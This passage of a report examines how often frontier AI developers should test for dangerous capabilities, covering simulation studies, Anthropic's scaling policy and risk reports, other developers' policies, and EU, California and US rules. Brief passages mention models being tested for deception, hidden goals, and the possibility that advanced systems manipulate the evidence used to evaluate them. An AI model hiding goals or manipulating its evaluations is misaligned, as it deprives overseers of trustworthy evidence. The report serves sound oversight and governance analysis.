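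If a model's true level is y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than some lower level x is:

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(s) ds), with the integral running from x to y

This is the chance that every test between x and y fails to detect the model's ability. If sensitivity is a constant k, the chance that the tests have still missed a threshold when the model is d units past it is e^(−kd). The average underestimate settles at 1/k, so doubling the tests' sensitivity halves the average underestimate.

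Bova and colleagues ran simulations on a scale from 0 to 10, with the danger threshold at 5 and models gaining one unit per time step. They compared two suites of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. When sensitivity was constant across the scale, the more sensitive suite detected that a model had crossed the threshold after half a time step on average, and the less sensitive one after one and a half. The less sensitive suite missed the crossing in just under 10% of cases.

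Next, they cut both suites' sensitivity above level 6 to almost nothing, as might happen if evaluators had no money to build harder tests. The stronger suite now missed about 10% of crossings, and the weaker one missed 40%. The weaker suite's average lag was 1.27 steps, which is shorter than before, but this average leaves out the crossings it never detected, so it doesn't show an improvement. When they moved the danger threshold above the point where sensitivity dropped off, both suites missed more than 80% of crossings.

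The reverse approach, with strong tests for severe dangers and very weak ones below level 6, increased the average lag by about one step. By the time models reached the threshold, the developer's estimate was far too low, so a dangerous model could have surprised them.

The simulations show two ways for testing to fail:

- **Biased estimates.** Models improve past the range that the tests cover well, and the developer's estimate falls further and further below their true level.
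- **Lagging detection.** The tests cover the approach to a threshold but not the range just beyond it, so a model that slips past the first tests may go undetected for a long time.

Bova and colleagues think competition makes both more likely. In one simulation, a developer invests heavily in tests at first and then cuts back under market pressure. Its estimates become more accurate for a while because the early investment paid for tests of capability levels that models had not yet reached. Once models pass those levels, accuracy collapses. A good record of tracking capabilities may therefore be misleading if the developer has stopped building harder tests.

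Unlike the delay formula, their model also assumes that results persist, so repeating a test on a better AI model adds nothing at levels already covered. New information comes only from tests at levels the AI model has newly reached or from newly added tests. If this assumption is closer to the truth, a developer that moves from half-yearly to quarterly testing with the same tasks gains less than the delay formula implies.

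They recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests close to the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. A developer that concentrates on the current frontier falls behind whenever progress is faster than it expected, and one that concentrates on a distant threshold may not notice models approaching it. They also warn that a developer that starts late has to spend more in less time for the same chance of detection, and knows less about where to spend it.

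The model can't produce an interval in months because its numbers are illustrative and were not fitted to real tests. The paper reviews published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and concludes that the sensitivity of either is hard to infer. It also acknowledges that real tests produce false alarms and that the worst risks may come from a combination of capabilities, which a single scale does not capture. The paper's result about test coverage is more useful than any of its individual percentages. That result follows from the fact that a developer cannot detect a capability it has no test for.

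### Testing more often as training scales up

The interval formula assumes that capability grows smoothly, but a developer that tests only finished models sees it grow in steps. At ninefold growth a year, a company that trained one large model annually would get the whole increase at once, three times what the buffer in the main example covers. The company can avoid this by testing checkpoints during training.

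Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposes that developers test increasingly often as a training run uses more computation. He suggests shortening the intervals exponentially after 10^22 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and never training beyond 10^26. Those figures reflect the models of 2023, but his argument for concentrating tests late in the run doesn't depend on them.

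When tests are spaced by multiples of compute, the longest gap within a training run comes at the end. Suppose a run lasts 90 days and uses the same amount of compute each day. If the developer tests at the end and at each fourfold increase in compute before that, the last three tests will fall on about days 6, 23 and 90. The developer will run no tests for more than two months between the last two, just as the model becomes stronger than any the developer has trained before.

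One reason to space tests this way is that researchers often find that capability rises by similar amounts each time compute grows by the same factor, so the last 67 days may bring no more progress than the 17 days before them. Hillebrandt's schedule makes more sense if the danger also depends on how far the model has moved beyond its predecessors. A developer can build a version of this into the interval formula by replacing B with the distance between its latest test result and the dangerous level. With ninefold growth and the other assumptions unchanged, a model that appears to be 54-fold below that level could wait up to 16 months for its next evaluation. The maximum wait falls to 10 months at 18-fold and 4 months at 6-fold.

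The longer intervals are only as reliable as the estimate of distance. A developer that wrongly believed it was 54-fold away could go more than a year without discovering its mistake. It would be safer to use this calculation only to shorten a fixed limit.

Hillebrandt also wants developers to be careful with new algorithms and data, whose effects are harder to predict than those of extra computation. A developer would first try a new training method in a small run, then pause and test the result. If the small model was already much better than the previous frontier model, the developer would stop, because a full run could produce a very large jump in capability. During larger runs, automatic checks would halt training if they found a sudden break in the trend.

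Developers can measure loss, the model's error in predicting text, almost continuously and with few resources. Testing what the model can do takes far more resources, and testing for dangerous skills is harder still. Hillebrandt suggests studying whether loss predicts the results of these other tests, but acknowledges that it may do so badly, since loss tends to improve early in training and some capabilities appear late. A crude test can also make gradual progress look like a jump. If it gives credit only for a perfect final answer, a model that has learned nine of ten steps will score zero until it learns the tenth.

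The proposal is a short post with no experiments and no estimates of how much the extra tests would cost or how often a false alarm would stop a run. It also focuses on growth in training computation, so a developer that followed it would still need separate triggers for tools and other improvements added after training.

### Assumptions behind the safety buffer

Any schedule that relies on early warning signs is also a forecast. It assumes that today's tests will give a warning before some future model becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list seven assumptions that such forecasts need and argue that developers cannot currently justify many of them:

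1. The developer has considered every relevant way in which the next models could cause harm.
2. Its test tasks are good measures of the precursor capabilities.
3. A model cannot become dangerous without those precursors.
4. Testers draw out the precursors adequately.
5. The gap in compute between precursor and dangerous capability is large enough, and testing frequent enough, to catch one before the other.
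6. The developer tracks everything that makes its models more capable, including data, architecture and training methods.
7. It can turn all this into accurate forecasts.

Of these, the fourth is a claim about u in the interval formula, the fifth about B, and the last two about g. The first three determine whether there is a buffer at all. If a model can carry out a cyberattack by a route that needs none of the skills on the developer's list, the tests will give no warning, however often the developer runs them.

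The fifth assumption causes the most trouble for scheduling. Barnett and Thiergart write that nobody has a method for predicting the size of the gap, or even whether it exists. In the table above, halving the buffer from 6 to 3 cut the limit from four months to about six days, a much larger effect than doubling the rate of progress. A developer could know its growth rate exactly and still not know whether to test every four months or every week.

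A long record of accurate forecasts would help, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers will have time to build one, because there may be few generations of models before dangerous ones arrive. New algorithms could also break a pattern that had held until then. As a first step, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends running the tests on smaller and weaker models and using the trend to forecast the next model's score. If developers published these forecasts in advance, outsiders could see how often they were right. Even accurate forecasts of test scores would not settle the fifth assumption, which is about the gap between a test score and real danger.

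Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts. They think development should stop if the defence is inadequate. Taken literally, this would halt any developer whose safety case depends on an assumption that they believe nobody can justify today. A developer that continues relies on its assumptions whether or not it writes them down. Publishing them would at least let others challenge the weakest ones, even if, as critics could argue, the standard asks for more certainty than any forecast can offer.

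Their objection limits what the interval formula can establish. A developer has good reason to shorten a schedule that fails even with generous values for B and u, but passing shows only that the schedule would be safe under those values. The objection also strengthens the case for putting safeguards in place early. If a precursor and a dangerous skill appear together, more frequent tests will not provide a warning, but existing safeguards may still prevent harm.

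### Cheap tests often, full evaluations when they move

In the main example, 81-fold growth allows one month between evaluations. Some studies with human experts take several weeks, so a team that ran every test monthly would hardly finish one round before starting the next. Developers can avoid this by running quick automated tests often and doing a full evaluation when the results change markedly.

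*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* explains when a developer can safely use an easier test in place of the full one. If a model is far from a dangerous capability, the full test may be expensive and uninformative, because the model scores close to zero and small improvements do not show. An easier test costs less and measures progress better at that level. The developer sets a "yellow line", a score on the easier test that a model should reach well before it could pass the full one. The less predictable the relationship between the two tests, the lower the line has to be.

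If the cheap test understates capability threefold instead of twofold, the interval formula gives no safe interval for a sixfold buffer and 81-fold growth. If the developer lowers the yellow line to create a twelvefold buffer, the limit becomes 1.8 months, and running the test every two weeks is well within that limit. However, the developer then has to begin full evaluations earlier, when the model appears to be at a twelfth of the dangerous level.

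Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. A test that runs every two weeks and gives a false alarm 5% of the time will trigger 1.3 unnecessary full evaluations a year. At 1%, it will trigger about one every four years, but the stricter standard will miss more real changes. Hillebrandt raises the same problem for automatic checks during training and proposes statistical corrections for the number of tests. A simpler option is to repeat the test on fresh tasks after a surprising result, before starting a full evaluation, if this takes only a day or two.

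The full evaluation must be ready to run when the quick test shows that it is needed. If a developer is close to a threshold and still has to recruit experts or write tasks, the weeks this takes count towards L. The AI Lab Watch post therefore says that the developer should either have the full tests prepared or be willing to pause until it has run them. The post suggests repeating evaluations every three months by default, but says the interval depends on the rate of progress and the level of risk. It adds that a developer that tests more often can use a smaller buffer.

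Google DeepMind (2025) describes a related arrangement, in which early-warning evaluations feed into broader assessments of what a model can do and whether the risk is acceptable. The main objection to relying on such warnings is that by the time a developer notices a jump in capabilities, the jump may already be larger than its safeguards can handle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises this objection and gives one developer's policy only 10% for evaluation frequency, partly because the policy tied new risk assessments to the discovery of meaningful new capabilities.

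The cheap test may also show no jump when the model improves, either because the test is saturated or because it measures general coding ability while the model improves at a specialised biological task. A developer that waited for the score to move might never start the full evaluation. To prevent this, the developer can set a fixed calendar limit and run the full evaluation when the score moves or the limit expires, whichever comes first. The limit still has to be short enough to be safe on its own, because the cheap test provides no protection in this case.

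## What evaluation intervals have developers adopted, and have they kept them?

Most developers' safety policies list events that require an evaluation but set no limit on the time between evaluations. Anthropic was the clearest exception for more than two years. Its policy limited both the time and the growth in effective compute between full evaluations, and the company publicly reported how well it had kept to those limits. In February 2026, it replaced the limits with a deadline for publishing reports.

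### Anthropic's testing rule

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for a new evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months, whichever came first. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the time limit to six months but kept the fourfold compute limit.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies, quotes the preliminary check in Anthropic's 2024 rule. Anthropic first had to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if automated tests in risky areas showed a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. If neither was true, the company didn't have to test further,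 but its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

Anthropic could not avoid this rule by scaling up in small steps, because each new model was compared with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. If a new model had 2.5 times the effective compute of that one, Anthropic could skip the assessment, but a second increase of the same size would bring the total to 6.25 times and require one.

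The six-month limit covered improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, which the compute limit missed. Anthropic explained that it used calendar time because it had no way to measure these improvements.

### The first year's record

When Anthropic introduced the 2024 version, it reviewed its first year and listed four lapses. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It had run some tests without basic elicitation techniques. It had replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tasks with tasks it considered better but had not updated the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous passage required. It had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy mentioned.

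Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was trivial, but the missing buffer was more serious because the safety of the interval depended on it. The company said it could not confidently predict the size of the buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered this acceptable while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later. It then changed the policy to acknowledge the problem. In the policy's first year, Anthropic kept almost exactly to a schedule it could not show to be safe in at least one domain. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that nobody can predict the gap between a precursor and a dangerous capability, other developers would probably have had the same difficulty.

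The three-day delay also led Anthropic to double the interval. The extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation, and the company wanted to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" in future.

This is a good reason to give testers more time, but a weak reason to double the interval between tests. A team can spend two months on an evaluation and still complete one every quarter if it starts early enough. A three-day overrun could have justified a grace period of a week or two.

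The longer interval could also leave developers too little time to respond. If capability grows ninefold a year and tests understate it by a factor of two, a sixfold buffer lasts six months. In the worst case, a developer that tests every three months would have three months left to respond, while one that tests every six months would have none. To make up for the extra three months of growth, better elicitation would have to cut the understatement from a factor of two to about 1.15.

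Anthropic did not publish an estimate of how much its elicitation improved, but it said it had probably not underestimated its models by much. If so, a six-month interval left nearly four months to respond, under the same assumptions about growth and the buffer, but slower testing was also less useful. Poor elicitation would have made slower testing more useful, but it would also have made the longer interval more dangerous.

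A better defence would have been that Anthropic's models in 2024 were far enough below the thresholds for either interval to be safe. That would have justified a longer interval for a while, but the interval would have needed to shorten as models approached the thresholds, and the 2024 rule didn't provide for this.

All of this comes from Anthropic's own review. The policy now also provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Most other developers would have trouble producing a similar record because they have no fixed interval to measure themselves against.

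### From testing deadlines to reporting deadlines

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and introduced risk reports, which assess the risk from all of the company's models together instead of from one launch. The April update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

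Each report covers every publicly available model. It also covers internal models that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those in an earlier report, which always include any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The report must describe the evaluation results and the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's own experts write it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it.

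Some events require an update between reports. If Anthropic releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than any in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis, which can be in the model's system card. If it determines that an internal model now falls within the scope of the reports, it has 30 days to publish a similar discussion. In the next full report, it must also examine how it decided to use that model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

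The 30 days run from the date the company determines that a model is in scope, not from the model's first use. If staff start using a new model on 1 March and the company makes that determination on 15 April, the discussion is due on 15 May, 75 days after first use. Version 3.1 does not limit how long the company can take to make the determination.

A deadline for reports also constrains testing less than the old rule did. Anthropic has to present evaluations of each model in scope, but the rules for risk reports don't say how recent those evaluations must be or limit growth in effective compute. If effective compute grew 81-fold a year, it would grow ninefold in six months, whereas the old rule would have required a comprehensive assessment once it had grown fourfold.

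The public gets more information in return. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund pointed out that a risk report goes further than a system card by assessing the overall level of risk and giving the company's reasons for going ahead. They wrote that no other frontier company did this in a structured way, and they especially welcomed the coverage of internal models. They had at first disliked the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

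Anthropic has kept changing its rules. Version 3.2, in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, refined the approach to updates on individual models between reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the company's August risk report lists the policy changes since the previous report, including a change to the dates that reports cover.

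That makes five versions in under five months. Anthropic announces and logs its revisions, so outsiders can see what changed, but it is hard to hold a company to a timing rule that it may revise before the first deadline. The policy is also voluntary. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports an objection from one critic, Nathan Calvin, that a separate framework Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic's commitment to report on its internal models within 30 days depends mostly on its willingness to keep it.

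### What other developers have committed to

The table shows the timing rules of ten policies. All except Anthropic's version 3.1 were in force when METR made its comparison in December 2025. A dash means the passages METR quotes set no such limit. The six-month figure for G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores the same twelve developers.

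| Policy | Time limit | Growth limit | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Six months of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods | Fourfold effective compute | Decision by the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 | Three to six months between risk reports | – | Significantly more capable public model; internal model that adds significant risk |
| OpenAI, version 2 | – | – | External deployment of any frontier model; internal agent that substantially advances the frontier; significant change in how a model is deployed; update with unexpectedly large gains |
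| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | – | – | First external deployment of a new frontier model; later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
| Microsoft | Six months, for a preliminary test | – | Pre-training, its completion, and deployment; a deeper assessment if the preliminary test shows frontier capabilities |
| Naver | Three months | Sixfold rise in performance | – |
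| Amazon | – | – | Training; deployment of a new frontier model; major update that could add capabilities |
| Meta | – | – | First checkpoint; further tests if the model does well enough |
| G42 | Six months, for an internal report on results | – | Preliminary tests that cannot rule out a hazardous capability |
| Magic | – | – | Score above 50% on a coding benchmark; public release of a model that is better at coding than any other |

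Naver, a South Korean internet company, has the shortest interval, three months, but it describes this as a goal and applies it only to the risk of losing control of an AI system. It would test sooner if performance rose sixfold, and it suggests estimating performance from the amount of computation.

Microsoft's six-month limit applies to a quick test the company uses to decide whether a model needs a deeper assessment. Six months is a long time to go without even the quick test. The limit probably matters most for models already in use, because Microsoft also runs the test during and after pre-training and before deployment. The company says it tests regularly to keep up with improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

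OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in its policy but sets no similar calendar limit. It treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because scaffolding and elicitation keep improving. But the policy's examples of when it applies are all changes that OpenAI makes itself, such as a new model, a new feature or permission to fine-tune. If another company published software that made an existing OpenAI model much better at cyberattacks, none of these examples would clearly require a new test, whereas a calendar limit eventually would.

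Magic, which builds coding models, and G42 had not trained frontier models when they wrote their policies. Both postpone the most intensive testing until a model gets close to the frontier. G42 presumes that a model is below a danger threshold if it does worse on relevant benchmarks than another company's model that testers have found to be clearly below that threshold. This saves a smaller developer a lot of work, but the presumption can be wrong if the other company's evaluation or the benchmarks are flawed.

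METR counts nine of the twelve policies as addressing the timing and frequency of evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the policies on whether they set a regular interval, and gives seven of the twelve 10% or less. At least four policies are therefore in both groups, which means they cover when the developer will test but include little or nothing about how often.

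Only Anthropic scored 100%, because no other policy specified both a fixed time and a change in compute. Anthropic has since dropped that rule. Naver scored 90% even though its time limit was half as long as Anthropic's, so these scores measure whether a policy sets an interval more than whether the interval is short enough. A short interval is also of limited use if the developer has no plan for a bad result. Naver scored 8% for its treatment of risk overall, and its policy described no measures to protect its models from theft.

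The scores are for written policies, and the paper warns that a company's practice may be better or worse than its policy. It also suggests that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they are under less pressure to carry them out. Naver's quarterly goal is therefore weak evidence that a frontier developer could test every quarter.

### Why fixed intervals gave way to triggers

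Google made a change similar to Anthropic's. Its 2024 framework set an evaluation interval of every sixfold increase in compute, but by version 3.0 it had replaced that interval with triggers. OpenAI's 2026 account of its process also ties safety reviews to each step from research to release.

Anthropic made the change partly because effective compute is hard to measure when much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, tools and better data. It also had little basis for choosing fourfold over any other limit without a reliable estimate of the safety buffer.

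Developers release models so often that a rule tied to releases can lead to more tests than a fixed schedule would. If OpenAI assessed each of the five GPT-6 models it released in September and October 2026, it tested more often than any fixed schedule in the table requires.

Another likely reason is that outsiders can easily see when a company misses a fixed deadline. Anthropic had to report a three-day overrun as a failure to follow its policy, even though it believed the delay had produced better evaluations. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

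The developers' best argument for triggers is that they direct work to where it is needed. According to Google's framework, a material change in capabilities may alter a model's risks or undermine the company's reasons for considering them acceptable. If nothing has changed, repeating the same tests will probably give the same answer, and the testers could have spent those weeks on a new model. Similarly, Charnock and colleagues argue that outside assessments on a fixed schedule may not happen when they are most needed. A predictable date also lets the developer prepare, for example by choosing which documents to show or influencing how staff behave.

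But they also see advantages in a fixed schedule. Nobody has to decide whether another review is needed, and repeated assessments show whether the developer has fixed earlier weaknesses. They add that developers can combine the two approaches, as Anthropic and Naver did by setting both a date limit and a growth limit.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that a trigger in Google's policy may still come too late for the company to prepare safeguards. How serious this is depends on when the jump in capabilities appears and which risk is involved. Google uses automated benchmarks to look for new capabilities, for instance when a training run ends. If they show a jump before release, Google can hold the model back while it builds safeguards against misuse by customers. It then loses sales because of the delay, but customers don't get access to a dangerous model.

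While a release is held back, thieves could still steal the model, and the developer's own staff may already be using it. The objection is much stronger for these risks, because the safeguards have to be in place when the capability appears. It is also strong when a released model improves through better tools, because customers already have access. In its framework, Google says only that the end of a training run "may" trigger the benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how early the company would notice a jump in capability in either case.

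Triggers also leave more to the developer's judgement than fixed intervals do. A reader can check whether six months have passed, but not whether a model is "significantly more capable" or has "meaningful new capabilities", unless the developer defines those phrases. The scoring paper found that Google had made some of its definitions vaguer. Version 2.0 of Google's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a threshold for AI research, while version 3.0 referred to substantial acceleration from "historical rates" without giving a number.

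Developers may also have an incentive not to notice that a trigger has occurred. Williams and Freund report that this was one of Anthropic's own arguments against its old policy, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. The new updates between reports could create a weaker form of the same incentive. Publishing a discussion within 30 days is far less disruptive than pausing, but it could still draw attention to a model that the company would rather keep quiet about.

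### How risk reports have worked

Anthropic had already begun to write separate reports on sabotage risk before version 3.0. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised one for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Its first risk report to cover its models together also came out that February, and another followed in August. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) covered the August report on 17 August, less than six months after version 3.0 took effect, so the report met the deadline.

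The 186-page August report focused on Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable, unreleased successor that Anthropic called Model 2. According to SC Media, Anthropic staff used Model 2 heavily to write software and automate engineering work. Anthropic described it as a noticeable improvement, though a smaller one than Mythos Preview had been. If the company had published risk assessments only at launches, the public might have learned nothing about Model 2 for months.

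Anthropic also raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents that involved its models. Periodic reports are well suited to such evidence because incidents can happen between launches.

In one section of the report, Claude reviews the risk assessment. This review may catch errors, but it can't be independent evidence, because much of the report is about whether Claude models might have hidden goals. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic warns that more advanced systems might manipulate the evidence developers use to judge them.

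Version 3.1 requires Anthropic to arrange independent review by people only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. To count as highly capable, a model must cross the threshold for automating AI research. The reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company, receive an almost complete version of the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

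Anthropic calls this an experiment because no well-established organizations do such reviews. Williams and Freund reply that the company could do more to help create such organizations, for example by committing to work with them. Until then, they write, Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report, together with other internal data. METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November. It accepted that the risk from the models of 15 July was low but questioned the report's account of how much progress had sped up. The review helps readers of the redacted version, who could not have judged this for themselves.

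The review came at least 80 days after the report and 113 days after the date of the models it discussed. It was part of a larger study, so the 30-day target is not a fair standard for it. But by November Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and finished training at least two more models it had not released, and METR's reassurance about the July models did not cover them.

Within days, the company's own position had also changed. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes this threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. The company based its statement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, states that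 Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

It is less clear what the determination requires Anthropic to do. Under version 3.1, expecting progress to double is enough to meet the threshold, but a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses it. On that wording, a heavily redacted report on Mythos 5.2 would not need an outside review, even though Anthropic has declared the threshold met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could still ask for a review.

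The list of events that require an update between reports has a similar gap. In version 3.1, every event on the list concerns a particular model, so a conclusion about the whole company's rate of progress would not require an update. The public learned of such a conclusion from a document written for investors. If Anthropic uses the full six months, its next risk report is not due until February 2027.

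## What timing do laws and governments require?

The European Union and California require developers to do certain work before releasing a model and to report at set times afterwards, but neither sets a minimum number of days for testing before release. The American federal government can examine some models for up to 30 days before other outsiders get them, but developers take part voluntarily.

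### The EU's law and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means risks specific to the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market. *Article 55* requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The article sets no interval in months. *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage, adds that developers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and keep assessing its risks after that.

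The deadlines are in the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that rejects the Code isn't bound by its deadlines, but it must still evaluate its models and show the European Commission in some other way that it complies. The Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

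The safety rules in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) require the developer to run light evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. The developer chooses and justifies the trigger points for these evaluations, which can be dates, amounts of training computation, stages of development, or changes in who can use the model or what tools it has. The Code doesn't set how far apart the trigger points should be. If the results are worrying, the developer has to investigate further or start a full assessment.

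The developer must always complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies, which saves time on minor updates. The developer decides how much risk to accept, but it must define its criteria in advance, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. This makes the criteria harder to relax as a launch approaches.

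The assessment must include a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements made after the tests. Both are in the formula for a safe evaluation interval, but the Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Accurate estimates would give regulators some warning of the next difficult decision.

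After release, the developer must update its report if it has reason to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. Further post-training, new tools or a serious incident could do this. So could a better testing method developed by someone else, which the examples in OpenAI's policy don't clearly cover. If the developer has to update the report because it changed the model, it must finish a new full assessment before customers get the changed version. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time".

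There is also a calendar limit. A developer must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update in three situations:

- The model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
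- The model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe under the Code.

This six-month limit will rarely matter to a developer that replaces its best model every two or three months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so an update would have been due on 9 December. By then, it had released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and each new model needs its own assessment. The limit matters more when a developer keeps one model on sale for a long time and gradually improves the tools around it. Six months is then a weak safeguard, because the main example of the interval formula gave only four months, even at the slower rate of progress.

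The limit also applies only to models on the market. A developer that uses a stronger model internally for a year must run light evaluations and respond to the results, but the Code sets no date for a full assessment.

The Code's guidance on testing time may affect schedules more than the six-month rule. Under the Code, both the developer's own staff and outside evaluators should have enough time to design, run, debug and analyse their tests. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods, which is far longer than the few days some testers described to Axios. Because the figure is an example, a developer could argue that a familiar automated test needs less time.

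The AI Office may not see the full results before release. If it believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver its report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The developer must still finish the assessment before release. Fifteen business days is about three weeks, more than a third of the 56 days between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

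### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main safety duties apply to developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The timing rules appear in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation.

A large developer must publish a report before or at the same time as it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The report, which can be a system card, must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Because the developer can publish it on launch day, nobody outside the company is guaranteed time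 to read it before customers start using the model.

The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Anthropic finished training a new model roughly every month or six weeks in the second half of 2026, so one quarterly summary could cover two or three models. The law sets a deadline for reporting assessments but no interval for carrying them out, much like Anthropic's own rule for risk reports.

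SB 53 could still make developers' intervals more reliable, because large developers have to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer committed in its framework to an evaluation every three months, even a three-day overrun like Anthropic's could break the law. But this also gives cautious developers a reason to leave specific intervals out of their frameworks. Developers can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

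| Event | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | California's SB 53 (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Full assessment before release; report by release or up to 15 business days later | Report before or at release |
| Major change to a released model | New assessment before release if the developer made the change | Report before or at release |
| No new release | Updated report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | – |
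| Internal use | Light evaluations at trigger points | Summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Review of the developer's framework | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |
| Serious incident | Initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois lawmakers chose annual audits. A yearly audit can check whether a company follows its procedures, but it would usually come too late to affect any one release decision, because a developer that replaces its best model every two to three months would make four to six such releases between audits.

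### The American order of 2 June 2026

By May 2026, five American developers had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, test their models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also renegotiated their 2024 agreements.

President Trump then signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. The order required federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would also help choose those partners, who would get early access so that they can strengthen their defences. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because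 the period ends when the partners get the model.

A model is covered if it passes a threshold on a classified benchmark. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, explains that the benchmark measures advanced cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency sets the threshold in consultation with other officials. A model that is weak at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently fall outside the 30-day review, though CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements.

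The length of the review was negotiated. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR (2026), a Washington consultancy. Thirty days looks more like a compromise between those figures than an estimate of how long a cyber evaluation takes, although it is close to the EU Code's 20 business days.

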